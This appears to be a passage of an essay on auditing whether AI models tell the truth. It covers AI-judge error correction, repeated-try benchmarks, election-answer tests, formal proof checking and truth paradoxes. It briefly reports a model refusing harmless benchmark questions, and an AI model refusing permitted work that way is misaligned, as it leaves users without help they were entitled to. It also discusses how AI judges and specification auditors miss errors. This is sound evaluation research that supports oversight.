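0.90 = 0.95*t* + 0.10(1 − *t*)

0.80 = 0.85*t*

*t* ≈ 0.94

So about 94% of the answers are right, and the raw pass rate understates the model's accuracy. The formula is the same as the one for errors in claim extraction. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend this correction, which goes back to a 1978 method for interpreting medical tests. They also show that the direction of the bias depends on the model's accuracy. With the judge in this example, a perfect model would score 95% and a model that was always wrong would score 10%, so the raw score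 is too high for models that are right less than two thirds of the time and too low for better ones.

To estimate the judge's two rates, the auditor has people grade some of the same answers. When most answers are right, the estimate of how many are right depends heavily on the share of right answers that the judge passes. If that share is 92%, not 95%, a pass rate of 90% implies that about 98% of answers are right. If it is 98%, the estimate falls to 91%. Doubling the share of wrong answers that the judge passes, from 10% to 20%, would only lower the estimate from 94% to 93%.

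The correction also can't fix mistakes in the human grades. Lee and colleagues define true accuracy as the share of answers that people judge correct, so it measures human approval rather than fact. If the graders rely on the history book with the misprint, 1658 will still count as a right answer in the corrected figure.

An auditor also can't safely measure a judge once and reuse the result for every model. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) measures a judge by the share of right answers it passes minus the share of wrong answers it passes. This is 0.85 for the judge above and zero for one that ignores the answers. On a set of biology questions, one AI judge scored 0.38 on one small model's answers and only 0.09 on another's. Fiedler shows that applying one model's correction to another can lead an auditor to conclude confidently that the more accurate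 model is the worse one.

Recent measurements of how often AI judges err vary widely. Some judges are too lenient. *Unjamming Deferrals* (2026) tested a chatbot that answers students' questions about policies. An AI judge gave its answers an average of 1.44 out of 2 for correctness, while human raters gave them 1.24. The judge and the raters agreed about individual answers only slightly more often than chance would predict. In *SLMJury* (2026), roughly 60–65% of the mistakes made by the three best small judges were wrong answers that they passed.

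Other studies found almost perfect agreement between AI judges and people, but their samples weaken this evidence. *From Passive Response to Proactive Correction* (2026) reports agreement of 0.94, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, but it left out answers on which the two human graders disagreed, which were probably the hard ones. In *Are LLM Assistants Regulatory Ready?* (2026), which tested answers about the EU's AI Act, a human reviewer agreed with the judge in all 50 sampled cases. By the arithmetic for clean samples, the disagreement rate across all cases could still be almost 6%.

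Using several judges helps only to a limited extent, because they tend to make the same mistakes and a majority vote can't correct a mistake that most of them make. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) examined 92 errors that one AI judge made on a health benchmark. Three other judges repeated the wrong verdict 56% of the time, about twice as often as if their errors had been independent.

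### One try or every try

A model can answer the same question correctly on Monday and wrongly on Tuesday, which a single rate doesn't show. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, gave 18 models 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions came in families of four close variants, and each model tried each question six times. From the results, Kelly and colleagues estimated how often a model would be right on a single try, on all of 16 tries (four at each question in a family), and on at least one of the 16:

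| What has to be right | GPT-6.2 Astra | Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| A single try | 97.8% | 91.2% |
| All 16 tries | 92.4% | 63.0% |
| At least one of 16 tries | 100% | 99.3% |

The models are 6.6 points apart when scored on a single try and 29.4 points apart when all 16 tries must be right. The answers and the standard of correctness are the same in both cases; only the quantifier differs. The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try, but averaged 85.8% when all 16 had to be right.

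If Claude Opus 5.5's errors had been spread at random, it would have got all 16 tries right for only about 23% of families, since 0.912¹⁶ is about 0.23. It did much better because its errors were concentrated on certain questions. On average across the models, about half of the shortfall on all 16 tries came from questions that a model got wrong every time. Asking again won't expose those errors, because the model will repeat them.

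Kelly and colleagues deliberately chose questions that at least one earlier model had got wrong, so these figures aren't error rates for ordinary use. A second model reviewed the answers that their AI judge had marked wrong and found that about 3% might have been right, but they didn't check for wrong answers that the judge had passed.

Refusals counted as failures, on the grounds that a model shouldn't refuse such harmless questions. Claude Opus 5.5 refused on 1.6% of tries. Without these refusals, its score for all 16 tries would have been 67.4% instead of 63.0%.

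### Silence, omissions and old news

*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021), an older benchmark, treated refusals the opposite way. Its 817 questions, such as "What happens if you smash a mirror?", invite answers based on popular misconceptions. An answer counted as truthful if it asserted nothing false, so a model that always replied "No comment" would be scored as perfectly truthful.

The logic of the general claim also implies this. "For all p, if the model says that p, then p" holds of a model that says nothing, because the first half of the conditional is never met. "For all x, if the model says x, then x is true" holds of that model for the same reason, so neither using nor removing the word "true" causes the problem. Anyone who wants a useful model must require more than the absence of falsehoods.

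Lin and colleagues therefore counted informative answers separately. The best model they tested, a version of GPT-3, answered 58% of the questions truthfully, but only 21% of its answers were both true and informative. A person who could use the internet scored 94% and 87%. Another 42% of the model's answers were informative but false, so about a third of its informative answers were true. An auditor could report 58%, 33% or 21% for the same model, depending on whether refusals count as successes, are excluded or count as failures.

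Two tests of AI answers about the November 2026 US midterm elections show that the error rate also depends heavily on what counts as an error. *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026) reports on a test of seven chatbots and AI search tools for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good. In an October sample, 13.9% of answers about voting logistics were "outdated or inaccurate on a stated fact". A smaller group, 5.9%, could mislead a voter into missing a deadline, going on the wrong day or skipping a required step.

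An "outdated" answer counts fully as false here. If a model gives the deadline for the last election as the deadline for this one, its claim is false, even though the same words were true two years ago. The label "outdated" is still useful because it suggests that the model relied on an old source.

The research group ISD got a much higher figure in *Chatbots and the Ballot Box US elections* (2026), where 29% of answers to general questions in English were incomplete, inaccurate or outdated. But 16% of answers were merely incomplete or unclear, while 6% were outdated and 6% inaccurate. The outdated and inaccurate answers add up to 12%, close to Gardner's 13.9%, though this may be a coincidence because the tests used different questions. Comparing 29% with 13.9% would be a mistake in any case, because an answer can leave out something important without saying anything false.

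Both tests counted whole answers, and an answer usually makes several claims. If each answer made ten claims, 98.5% of all claims were true and errors fell at random, about 14% of the answers would contain an error. The rate for whole answers is therefore more useful than the rate for claims to a voter who needs every step to be right.

In Gardner's test, 32% of the answers to voting questions in Spanish were a refusal, an error or no answer, compared with 14% for the same questions in English. Counting only false statements would make the Spanish answers look better than they were.

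### From a rate to an answer nobody has checked

People mostly use a rate to decide whether to believe an answer that they haven't checked. Suppose the federal official who asked about the Danube has no assurance that everything the model says is true, but does have the result of an audit. The official could reason:

1. About 94% of the model's answers to questions of this kind are true.
2. The model's answer to this question is that the Danube flows into the Black Sea.
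3. Therefore it is probably true that the Danube flows into the Black Sea.
4. Therefore the Danube probably flows into the Black Sea.

This is an indirect audit of the answer, because all the evidence is about the model's record. Unlike the inference from "everything", this one can have true premises and a false conclusion, and new information can weaken it. If the official learns that the model often confuses rivers, 94% is no longer the right figure.

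The rate therefore depends heavily on which answers count as "of this kind". In Gardner's test, a voter who knew only that an answer came from one of the seven products could be about 86% confident that it contained no wrong or outdated facts. But the rate was about 90% for ChatGPT, 75% for Copilot and 67% for Claude, so a voter who knows which product gave the answer should use that product's rate. Likewise, a buyer can learn little from a vendor's claim that its model is "95% accurate" without knowing which questions were asked, which product settings were used and how refusals were counted.

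The indirect audit needs the word "true", or a substitute for it, at the first step. A list of facts the auditor confirmed in earlier checks, such as that Canberra is the capital of Australia and that 37 + 15 = 52, doesn't support any claim about the Danube. The support comes from the match between those facts and the model's answers, which we have to state in a form that also covers its next answer. "Most of its answers are true" does this, and so does "Things are usually as its answers describe them".

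Relying on many such answers together is much riskier. If each answer has a 94% chance of being true and the errors are independent, the chance that ten answers are all true is only about 54%. The official could reasonably believe each of the ten while doubting a report that depends on all of them. With a thousand answers, the official should be almost certain that some are false, without knowing which.

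## Proving that everything a system says is true

A sample can't establish that all of a model's answers are true unless it includes almost every answer. A proof might, if we know enough about how the model produces them. For example, a very simple program might print only sentences of the form "If p, then p", such as "If it is raining, then it is raining". Nobody needs to grade its outputs, because anyone who understands "if" and "true" can see that they will all be true. But someone whose whole theory of truth is the equivalence schema will find this surprisingly hard to prove.

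### Why the instances don't add up

A single output is easy to deal with:

1. If it is raining, then it is raining. (Logic)
2. "If it is raining, then it is raining" is true if and only if, if it is raining, then it is raining. (Schema)
3. Therefore "If it is raining, then it is raining" is true.

The same three lines work for any other sentence we put in. What we want to prove, though, is the general statement:

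Every sentence of the form "If p, then p" is true.

Tarski realised in the 1930s that the instances of the schema can't prove statements like this one. The reason is that a proof has a finite number of lines:

1. A proof can use only finitely many instances of the schema, and each instance concerns one sentence.
2. List the sentences that those instances concern, and let "listed-true" mean "true and on the list".
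3. Put "listed-true" in place of "true" in those instances. They all still hold, because the two words agree about every sentence on the list.
4. The proof assumes nothing else about "true", so it would work equally well for "listed-true". It would then prove that every sentence of the form "If p, then p" is listed-true.
5. That is false, because there are infinitely many such sentences and the list is finite.
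6. So there is no such proof.

The same argument applies to other general laws. The schema doesn't imply that every sentence is either true or false, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Semantic Theory of Truth* notes. It also doesn't imply that a conjunction is true whenever both its parts are. Halbach (2015) writes in *Classical compositional truth* that Tarski rejected a theory made up only of the schema's instances because it would lack "the most important and most fruitful general theorems".

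In 1993 Anil Gupta turned this into an objection to Horwich's minimalism, and the objection is now known as the generalization problem. Horwich holds that the instances of the schema, together with theories of other subjects, explain every fact about truth. One such fact is that every sentence of the form "If p, then p" is true. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains the objection, anyone who has the concepts of truth and "if" can know this without research, so a theory that claims to give the meaning of "true" should let us derive it. Scott Soames added that a person could know every axiom of Horwich's theory and still wonder whether there were further propositions to which "true" applied differently.

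### Replies to the generalization problem

Horwich first proposed a new rule of inference that takes us from infinitely many premises, one for each proposition, to the conclusion that all propositions have a given property. Zhang and Horsten (2023) give two reasons for rejecting it. People can't go through infinitely many premises, so the rule can't explain how we know the conclusion. The rule is also far too strong, because adding it to the usual axioms of arithmetic would prove every arithmetical truth, which no theory with a definite list of axioms can do.

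His second reply, from 2001, is more realistic. Someone who can show that any given F is G, and recognises that they can, will conclude that every F is G. In this case, we notice that the three-line proof works for any sentence, so we accept the general statement.

Bradley Armour-Garb objected that a later version of this reply is circular. He argued that to be aware that we are disposed to accept each sentence of the form "If p, then p" as true is to be aware that we are disposed to accept that they all are, which is what Horwich was trying to explain. Oms answers in *Conceivability, Minimalism and the Generalization Problem* that we gain this awareness by trying, and failing, to imagine a sentence of that form that we would have no reason to accept. From this failure we conclude that we would accept any such sentence.

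This seems a fair account of how people come to believe the general statement, but it doesn't explain why they are entitled to believe it. Zhang and Horsten therefore turn Horwich's psychological claim into a rule of reasoning. We can prove that every sentence of this form has a three-line proof. But to get from "For each of these sentences, there is a proof that it is true" to "Each of these sentences is true", we have to assume that our proofs are reliable. This kind of assumption is called a reflection principle, and its fullest form states that everything a given formal system proves is true. *Minimalism and the generalisation problem* (2018) also replaces the psychology with a notion of believability.

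Field suggested reasoning with the schema itself. We write out the three lines with the letter "p" left in place, and a further rule takes us from the last line to the general statement. *A Deductive Solution to the Generalisation Problem for Horwich's Minimalism about Truth* (2023) similarly argues that one example is enough if we treat it as arbitrary, just as a student can prove a theorem about all triangles from one drawing. The student's proof works because it relies only on what holds of every triangle, and a proof about truth must likewise rely only on what holds of every instance of the schema. That means using the schema as a general rule, which is more than accepting each of its instances. But Field's reply adds nothing about the nature of truth, so a deflationist can probably accept it.

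Ramsey's propositional quantifiers also solve the problem. Suppose "x is true" means "for some p, x is the claim that p, and p". Any claim of the form in question is, for some p, the claim that if p, then p. Since it is the case that if p, then p, the claim is true. This proof works for anyone who thinks we can understand "for some p" without already understanding "true".

### Adding "true" to arithmetic

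To find out what different principles of truth can prove, logicians add them to a well-understood theory, usually Peano arithmetic (PA), a standard set of axioms for the numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on. Besides axioms for addition and multiplication, PA has the principle of induction: if 0 has a property, and n + 1 has it whenever n does, then every number has it. PA includes a separate induction axiom for each property its language can express.

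Kurt Gödel showed how to assign numbers to sentences and proofs, so that statements about them become statements about numbers. PA can therefore express "There is no proof of 0 = 1 in PA". This sentence amounts to saying that PA is consistent, because an inconsistent system proves everything. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem implies that PA can't prove this sentence if PA is consistent.

The simplest theory of truth for PA adds the word "true" and every instance of the schema for sentences that don't themselves contain "true". This schema-only theory proves nothing new about numbers. Suppose that a proof of some arithmetical conclusion uses just two instances of the schema, for "2 + 2 = 4" and "7 is prime". We can then replace "x is true" throughout the proof with:

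x is the sentence "2 + 2 = 4", and 2 + 2 = 4; or x is the sentence "7 is prime", and 7 is prime.

With a few lines filled in, the result is a proof of the same conclusion without the word "true". The substitute works only for this proof, just as the scoring rule works only for a single log, but every proof has its own substitute. So in the schema-only theory, "true" is redundant in a strong sense, because we can remove it from any proof about numbers.

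Tarski's compositional theory has clauses that explain how the truth of a complex sentence depends on the truth of its parts. Those for "not" and "and" are:

- For every sentence A, "not A" is true if and only if A is not true.
- For all sentences A and B, "A and B" is true if and only if A is true and B is true.

There are similar clauses for "or", "every" and "some", and one for simple equations. Each clause is a single statement about all the sentences of arithmetic, which the schema does not provide. The two clauses above are enough to prove our general statement. In standard logic, "If A, then A" is equivalent to "Not both A and not A". The clause for "not" implies that this is true unless "A and not A" is true. The two clauses together imply that "A and not A" is true only if A is both true and not true, which is impossible. The proof doesn't depend on which sentence A is, so it covers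 all of them.

What the compositional theory can prove about numbers depends on whether we extend induction to properties defined with the word "true". The results below come from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Axiomatic Theories of Truth* (2005):

| Added to PA | Proves that every "If p, then p" is true | Proves that everything PA proves is true | New theorems about numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
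| Schema, with or without induction for "true" | No | No | None |
| Clauses, without induction for "true" | Yes | No | None |
| Clauses, with induction for "true" | Yes | Yes | Some, including that PA is consistent |

The proof that PA is consistent, which needs both the clauses and the extended induction, goes like this:

1. Every axiom of PA is true.
2. PA's rules of inference never lead from true sentences to one that isn't true.
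3. So if all the lines in every proof of n lines are true, the same holds for every proof of n + 1 lines.
4. By induction, every line of every proof is true. So everything PA proves is true.
5. "0 = 1" is not true, because 0 is not 1.
6. Therefore PA does not prove "0 = 1", which means that PA is consistent.

The fourth line applies induction to the property "every line of every n-line proof is true", which we can't express without "true" or a substitute. PA can't prove the last line, even though that line doesn't contain "true".

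Without extended induction, the theory proves nothing about numbers that PA doesn't already prove, even if we add an axiom stating that all of PA's induction axioms are true. But adding some principles that seem modest is enough to change this. One is that a true disjunction, whatever its length, has at least one true part. The clause for "or" gives us this for two parts, and so for three or four, but not for every length at once. If we add the general principle to the clauses, the theory proves that everything PA proves is true.

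### How thin is truth?

These results led to an objection to deflationism, usually called the conservativeness argument. A theory of truth is conservative over PA if adding it lets us prove no new sentences that are free of the word "true". Stewart Shapiro in 1998 and Jeffrey Ketland in 1999 argued that deflationists need a conservative theory and can't have an adequate one. Ketland (2013), in *Reflective Adequacy and Conservativeness*, credits an earlier version to Leon Horsten in 1995. In outline:

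1. If truth has no underlying nature and explains nothing, adding it to arithmetic should not lead to new theorems about numbers.
2. An adequate theory of truth must prove that everything PA proves is true.
3. Any theory that proves this also proves that PA is consistent, which is a new theorem about numbers.
4. So an adequate theory of truth is not a deflationary one.

"How thin can the notion of arithmetic truth be", Shapiro asked, if we can use it to learn more about numbers?

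Deflationists can't easily avoid this problem by going back to the schema. If they solve the generalization problem with a reflection principle for their own theory, as Zhang and Horsten propose, that principle also implies that PA is consistent. Volker Halbach proved in 2001 that adding such a principle to a slightly more general version of the schema gives exactly the compositional theory with extended induction, so it yields the new theorems along with the general laws of truth.

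Field replied in 1999 that "true" may appear in any explanation as long as it only serves to generalize. In the consistency proof, it generalizes over the lines of all possible proofs. The table partly supports Field, because Tarski's clauses alone prove nothing new about numbers, and the new theorems appear only when we extend induction, which is a principle about numbers. But a critic can point to the first row, where the schema with the same extended induction also proves nothing new. The new theorems therefore depend on both the clauses and the extended induction.

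Daniel Waxman argued in 2017 that deflationists can accept the demand for conservativeness, whichever of two views of arithmetic they hold. On one view, arithmetic describes a definite structure, the numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on, which settles every arithmetical question. PA's consistency then already follows from our conception of the numbers, even though PA can't prove it, so truth adds nothing. On the other view, arithmetic consists only of what PA's axioms give us. Deflationists who hold this view have a reason to reject extended induction, since it goes beyond those axioms.

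In *Deflationism and the Function of Truth*, Picollo and Schindler (2018) point out that both views may be wrong. Our understanding of arithmetic could be open-ended, so that we accept stronger axioms as we go along without ever settling every question. We would then have no fixed standard for deciding which theories of truth go too far. They themselves reject the first premise of the conservativeness argument. They show that "true" can replace the special quantifier "for every property" as well as "for all p". If we add "for every property" to PA, we can state induction as a single axiom, and the resulting theory proves that PA is consistent. Since "true" can serve the same function, we should expect it to lead to new theorems too.

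They also give an example from elementary logic. The usual rules for "and", "or" and "if" in intuitionistic logic, which is weaker than standard logic, don't let us prove "If p follows from 'if p, then q', then p". We can prove it if we add the standard rules for "not", although the sentence doesn't contain "not". Few people would conclude that "not" stands for some hidden part of reality. Adding even the plain schema to pure logic lets us prove something new, that at least two things exist, because the schema implies that one sentence is true and its negation isn't.

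Shapiro's side can answer that "for every property" is a substantial notion. Picollo and Schindler leave this open and claim only that "true" and the special quantifiers are either both substantial or both not. That seems enough to answer the conservativeness argument. The proof that PA is consistent used clauses for words like "not" and "and" but no account of what truth consists in, so a correspondence theorist and a deflationist can both accept every line. Deflationists must still give up the slogan that we never learn anything about other subjects from principles of truth.

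### What the checker's verdict supports

These questions matter in practice because AI models now write proofs that people check by computer. Lean is a widely used program for this. The author writes the statement and its proof in a formal language, and Lean accepts the proof only if every step follows its rules. If nobody has read the proof, "Lean accepted it" supports the conclusion only with several further premises:

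1. Lean accepted a proof of the formal statement F.
2. If Lean accepts a proof of F, then F follows from the axioms that the proof uses.
3. Whatever follows from those axioms is true.
4. F says that p.
5. Therefore p.

The first line comes from the log. The second is about software, and it could fail because of a bug or because the proof uses Lean's "sorry" command, which lets an author skip a step. The third is a reflection principle. Someone who relies on Lean's check needs this principle, but a mathematician who works through the proof and accepts each axiom doesn't, because they arrive at F themselves, much as a judge with an atlas doesn't need to know the model's track record.

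The fourth line concerns interpretation. In *SWE-PROOF*, Ma, Mikek and colleagues (2026) studied how often interpretation fails when models write formal statements about software. For each of 500 reports of real software problems from an established benchmark, they produced a specification (a formal statement of what the corrected code should do), code, and a proof that the code meets the specification. They did this in Lean and two other verification systems, Velvet and Nagini.

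One reported problem was that a plotting program cut off part of a histogram. The specification requires the code to find the smallest box around the plotted points. Every point must lie inside the box, and each side must touch a point. If a model had left out the requirement about the sides, code that returned an enormous box would meet the specification. Lean would correctly accept the proof, but the histogram would be too small to read.

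Ma and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.8 the reports and the existing code, and asked it to write its own specifications, along with code that provably met them. Three AI auditors then examined each specification, and a majority had to approve it:

| | Nagini | Velvet | Lean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passed the audit | 46.0% | 60.0% | 61.4% |
| Failed on faithfulness | 52.2% | 38.0% | 37.2% |
| Failed on soundness | 11.2% | 12.4% | 15.6% |

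A specification is faithful, in their sense, if it covers all the behaviour the report calls for, and sound if code that behaves as intended can meet it. Most failures were in faithfulness. The model described some functions correctly but left out others that the repair also depended on, so the proof was correct but established too weak a claim.

The model's proofs about its own specifications didn't help it repair the software. With Lean, 83.8% of its repairs passed the benchmark's hidden tests, compared with 85.0% when it wrote no specification. When Ma and colleagues supplied a correct specification, 95.2% passed. They also audited the specifications the model wrote while making repairs. Averaged over the three systems, 92.3% of specifications failed the audit when the repair failed the tests, and 50.5% failed even when the repair passed.

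Tests have the opposite weakness, because they check the right program but only on some inputs. Of the repairs made without any proof, 85.0% passed the hidden tests. Auditors then found inputs on which many of these still went wrong, which lowered the share to 58.2%. Nearly a third of the repairs that passed were therefore faulty, assuming the repair used as the answer key was itself correct.

Ma and colleagues call their auditors' verdicts "evidence rather than proof", and accept that nothing can guarantee that a formal specification matches what somebody wanted. The proof covers every possible input, but Lean checks a version of the code written in its own language, and the software people run is in Python. To compare the two, an AI agent translates the Lean version into Python, and the researchers run it alongside the real code on a sample of at least 100,000 generated inputs. They describe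 the translation as the weakest link in their guarantee.

### Löb's theorem

That leaves the third line, the reflection principle. It would be convenient if a formal system could prove its own. PA can't, because the principle implies that PA is consistent. One might blame the word "true" for this and try to do without it. Deleting "true" from "Everything S proves is true", where S is some formal system, gives a list of conditionals, one for each sentence of S:

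If S proves that p, then p.

"True" doesn't occur here. In the generalization problem, every instance was easy to prove and only the general statement was out of reach. In this case, even the instances are a problem, as a theorem that Martin Löb proved in 1955 shows. It applies to any formal system S that includes PA and whose proofs a computer can check:

If S proves "If S proves that p, then p", then S proves p.

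We can derive this from Gödel's second theorem, which covers every consistent system of this kind:

1. Suppose that S proves "If S proves that p, then p", but that S doesn't prove p.
2. Since S doesn't prove p, we can add "not p" to S as an axiom without causing a contradiction. Call the new system S+.
3. S+ proves "not p", and it also proves "If S proves that p, then p". So S+ proves "S does not prove p".
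4. But "S does not prove p" amounts to "S+ is consistent", for the reason in line 2. So S+ proves its own consistency.
5. By Gödel's theorem, no consistent system of this kind can do that. So the supposition in line 1 was wrong.

If S proved "If S proves that 0 = 1, then 0 = 1", then by Löb's theorem it would prove that 0 = 1. So a consistent system can't prove every instance of "If S proves that p, then p". It can prove only those instances whose "p" it can prove anyway. For example, PA proves "If PA proves that 2 + 2 = 4, then 2 + 2 = 4", but only because it proves that 2 + 2 = 4. The limit comes from what a system can prove about its own proofs, so deleting "true" doesn't remove it.

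A stronger system can prove the reflection principle of a weaker one, as the compositional theory with extended induction does for PA. But anyone who relies on that proof has to trust the stronger system, which can't prove its own reflection principle. Logicians have built infinite chains of such systems, but by Gödel's theorem no consistent system in these chains can prove its own consistency.

The case for trusting a checker's axioms therefore has to come from outside the system. Mathematicians can explain what the axioms mean and why they seem right, and point to their long use without a contradiction. A second, independently written checker gives some protection against bugs, but not against a false axiom that both checkers share. It is also hard to see how someone could accept all of PA's axioms and rules and still doubt that what they prove is true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy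 describes adding reflection principles as a way to make explicit the assumptions implicit in accepting a theory like PA. That is a good reason to accept PA's reflection principle, but it isn't a proof in PA.

An auditor should be suspicious of any system that seems to prove its own axioms consistent. Suppose a developer produced a proof, using only Lean's standard axioms and accepted by Lean, that those axioms never lead to 0 = 1. Either the checker has a bug, the formal statement doesn't mean what the developer thinks it means, or the axioms do lead to 0 = 1.

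## When models make claims about each other's truthfulness

Löb's theorem implies that a consistent proof system can't prove its own reliability, but a language model can easily write "Everything I say is true". It can also make this claim about another model, and such claims end up in the log when one model grades another. A judge who tries to grade them may encounter the liar paradox.

Suppose that the sixth answer in a numbered log is "Answer 6 is not true". The equivalence schema then leads to a contradiction:

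1. Answer 6 is "Answer 6 is not true". (Log)
2. "Answer 6 is not true" is true if and only if answer 6 is not true. (Schema)
3. Therefore answer 6 is true if and only if answer 6 is not true.

According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Tarski learned from his teacher Stanisław Leśniewski that the contradiction depends on three things: a sentence that refers to its own truth or falsehood, the schema, and ordinary logic. Any solution has to give up or limit at least one of them.

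A ban on all self-reference would be too broad. "This answer is in English" refers to itself and is plainly true. Kripke (1975), in *Outline of a Theory of Truth*, points out that we can name any string of words, so we could name the sentence "Jack is short" "Jack". The sentence would then be about itself, and it would be true. Gödel had also shown that arithmetic contains sentences that refer to themselves, so a general ban would rule out parts of arithmetic. Banning only sentences that mention themselves directly would not be enough, because two harmless-looking sentences can produce a paradox together.

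### Two models that audit each other

In Kripke's example, Jones says "Most of Nixon's assertions about Watergate are false". Normally we could check this by listing Nixon's assertions and grading each one. But suppose Nixon has said "Everything Jones says about Watergate is true", and that half of his other assertions about Watergate are true and half are false. If Jones has said nothing else about Watergate, each of the two statements is true if and only if it is false.

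The same thing can happen with two models. Suppose that model A audits model B and writes a single verdict, "Most of B's answers are false". B has given three answers:

| Answer | Text |
|---|---|
| B1 | Canberra is the capital of Australia |
| B2 | The Peace of Westphalia was concluded in 1658 |
| B3 | Everything A says is true |

B1 is true and B2 is false, so whether A's verdict is true depends on B3. If the verdict is true, B3 must be false. But then something A says is not true, and the verdict is the only thing A has said, so the verdict is not true. If the verdict is false, B3 must be true, and then the verdict is true as well.

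Suppose B had given the right date, 1648. Two of its three answers would be true, so A's verdict would be false whatever we think of B3. B3 would also be false, because A would have said something false. If B had instead kept the wrong date and also named Sydney as the capital, A's verdict and B3 would both be true. The two statements about truth have the same wording and meaning in all three cases, and only B's ordinary answers about the treaty and the city differ.

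Kripke concluded that no test of a sentence's wording or meaning can pick out the paradoxical ones in advance. He called ordinary statements about truth "risky" because unlucky facts can make them paradoxical without the speaker knowing. In his example, Bertrand Russell asked the philosopher G. E. Moore whether he always told the truth. Moore said no, and Russell considered this the only falsehood Moore had ever produced. But if everything else Moore said was true, his "no" was paradoxical. The same can happen when a model ends a list of answers with "At least one of my answers here is false". The disclaimer is true if the model made a mistake elsewhere in the list, and paradoxical if it didn't.

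### Grading in rounds

Most statements about truth cause no trouble, and Kripke described a way to grade them. A judge starts with the claims that don't mention truth or falsehood, then grades claims about those claims, and continues until a round produces no new grades. Kripke calls a sentence grounded if it gets a grade this way.

The judge doesn't always have to wait for every grade. The judge can mark "Everything B says is false" as false as soon as one of B's statements is graded true, but can mark it true only after all of them have been graded false.

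Here is how this works for a log in which two models accuse each other, adapted from another of Kripke's Watergate examples:

| Line | Model | Output | Grade | Round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | The Danube flows into the Black Sea | True | 1 |
| 2 | B | The Peace of Westphalia was concluded in 1658 | False | 1 |
| 3 | A | Everything B says in this log is false | True | 3 |
| 4 | B | Everything A says in this log is false | False | 2 |
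| 5 | C | Line 3 is true | True | 4 |

In the second round, line 1 shows that A has said something true, so line 4 is false. Line 3 can't be settled until the third round because line 4 is one of the statements it covers. Line 5 depends on line 3, so it is settled in the fourth round, and a fifth round would change nothing.

The judge never has to take back a grade, because later rounds only fill in blanks. Each round either grades at least one new line or ends the process, so a log of *n* lines that refer only to one another needs at most *n* rounds of grading. For a language with infinitely many sentences, the process may have to continue beyond every finite round, but Kripke showed that it still reaches a point where further rounds change nothing. The language then contains its own word for "true", which Tarski had proved impossible for languages in which that word must either apply or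 fail to apply to every sentence.

If line 1 had been "The Danube flows into the North Sea", grading would have stopped after the first round. Lines 1 and 2 would both be false, but the grades for lines 3 and 4 would depend on each other, and the grade for line 5 would depend on line 3. We could consistently call line 3 true and line 4 false, or the other way round, but no fact about rivers, treaties or the log would give us a reason to choose either option. Kripke calls such sentences ungrounded but not paradoxical. He reserves "paradoxical" for sentences that can't consistently be graded true or false, such as "Answer 6 is not true" when it is itself answer 6.

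### When a model vouches for itself

Suppose a model gives three correct answers and then adds "Everything I say is true". A judge can consistently grade this last statement as true, making all four statements true, or as false, making it the model's only false statement. Checking the other three answers gives no reason to prefer either grade.

"Everything I say is true" would have been false if one of the three answers had been wrong, so the facts can refute this endorsement but can't establish it.

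"All my answers above are true" is different because it doesn't apply to itself. The judge grades the earlier answers first, then grades this statement true if they are all true. The statement is useful as a summary, but the judge still has to check each answer. It could also be evidence for someone who hasn't checked, if the model's record shows that its answers are more often right when it adds such a statement. The evidence would come from that record rather than from the words themselves, which the model could also have added to wrong answers.

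Adding models doesn't help if they only vouch for each other. If A's only statement is "Everything B says is true" and B's only statement is "Everything A says is true", we can accept both or reject both. Kripke also describes an endless series of sentences, each stating that the next is true. A chain of judges who each endorse the next judge's verdict has the same problem unless at least one of them grades an answer about something other than a verdict.

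### Prior's theorem

The redundancy view can't resolve the liar paradox just by eliminating the word "true". The logician Arthur Prior proved that the paradox remains even when we use Ramsey's "for all p" to rewrite the liar's statement without "true" or "false". Slater (2004), in *Ramseying Liars*, credits an earlier version of the result to Goodstein, another logician who published on the paradox in the 1950s.

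The theorem is that whoever says that everything they say is false has said at least one true thing and at least one false thing. Let Q be short for "for all p, if M says that p, then not p", and suppose that M says that Q. The proof is short:

1. If Q, then whatever M says is not so. M says that Q, so not Q.
2. Q therefore implies its own negation, so not Q.
3. M says that Q, and not Q. So M has said something false.
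4. Since not Q, for some p, M says that p, and p. So M has said something true.

The words "true" and "false" in the last two lines are only for readability. The proof uses only ordinary logic and the rule that whatever holds for all p holds for any particular claim. It doesn't use the equivalence schema or a truth predicate, so the paradox remains even without the word "true".

The theorem is hard to believe, though it isn't a contradiction. Suppose M's log has only one line, "Everything I say is false". If M thereby said that everything it says is false, then by the theorem it also said something else. Yet it seems absurd that we could deduce by logic that M made a second claim when the log contains one short sentence. The proof also works if we replace "says" with "thinks", "hopes" or "fears". Anyone who fears that all their fears are unfounded must have another fear that is well founded.

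### What did the model say?

Bacon (2019), in *Radical Anti-Disquotationalism*, blames the step from the words to what someone says with them. We naturally assume that a speaker who utters "Everything I say is false" thereby says that everything they say is false, and nothing else. By Prior's theorem, this can't be right for M. That leaves three possibilities:

- M said nothing at all.
- M said that everything it says is false, and also said something else.
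- M said something, but it wasn't that everything it says is false.

The medieval philosopher Thomas Bradwardine seems to have thought that such a speaker says more than one thing. Many recent writers prefer to say that M said nothing, which avoids explaining what the unexpected claim was. Bacon argues that M did say something, but not what its words suggest.

One of his reasons is a case where a paradoxical sentence seems to convey information. You are in a room whose number you don't know, and the sentence on the board is "The only sentence written on the board in room 101 is untrue". If you trust this sentence, you can rule out that the board in room 101 has just "Snow is white" written on it. You would draw this conclusion whichever room you were in. But if you are in room 101, the sentence is a liar sentence, and on the view that liar sentences have no content, you learned this from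 a sentence without any.

A defender of that view could reply that you only treated the sentence as if it had content, as people sometimes do with a meaningless remark. Bacon anticipates this reply and points out that the sentence still has some relation to the possibilities competent readers would rule out, and that we could build a new paradox about that relation.

He proposes that "says that" is vague, and that many relations between words and claims could equally well count as "saying". He thinks that few of these relations connect even "Snow is white" to the claim that snow is white, so an auditor who took the proposal literally would have trouble working out what any output claims.

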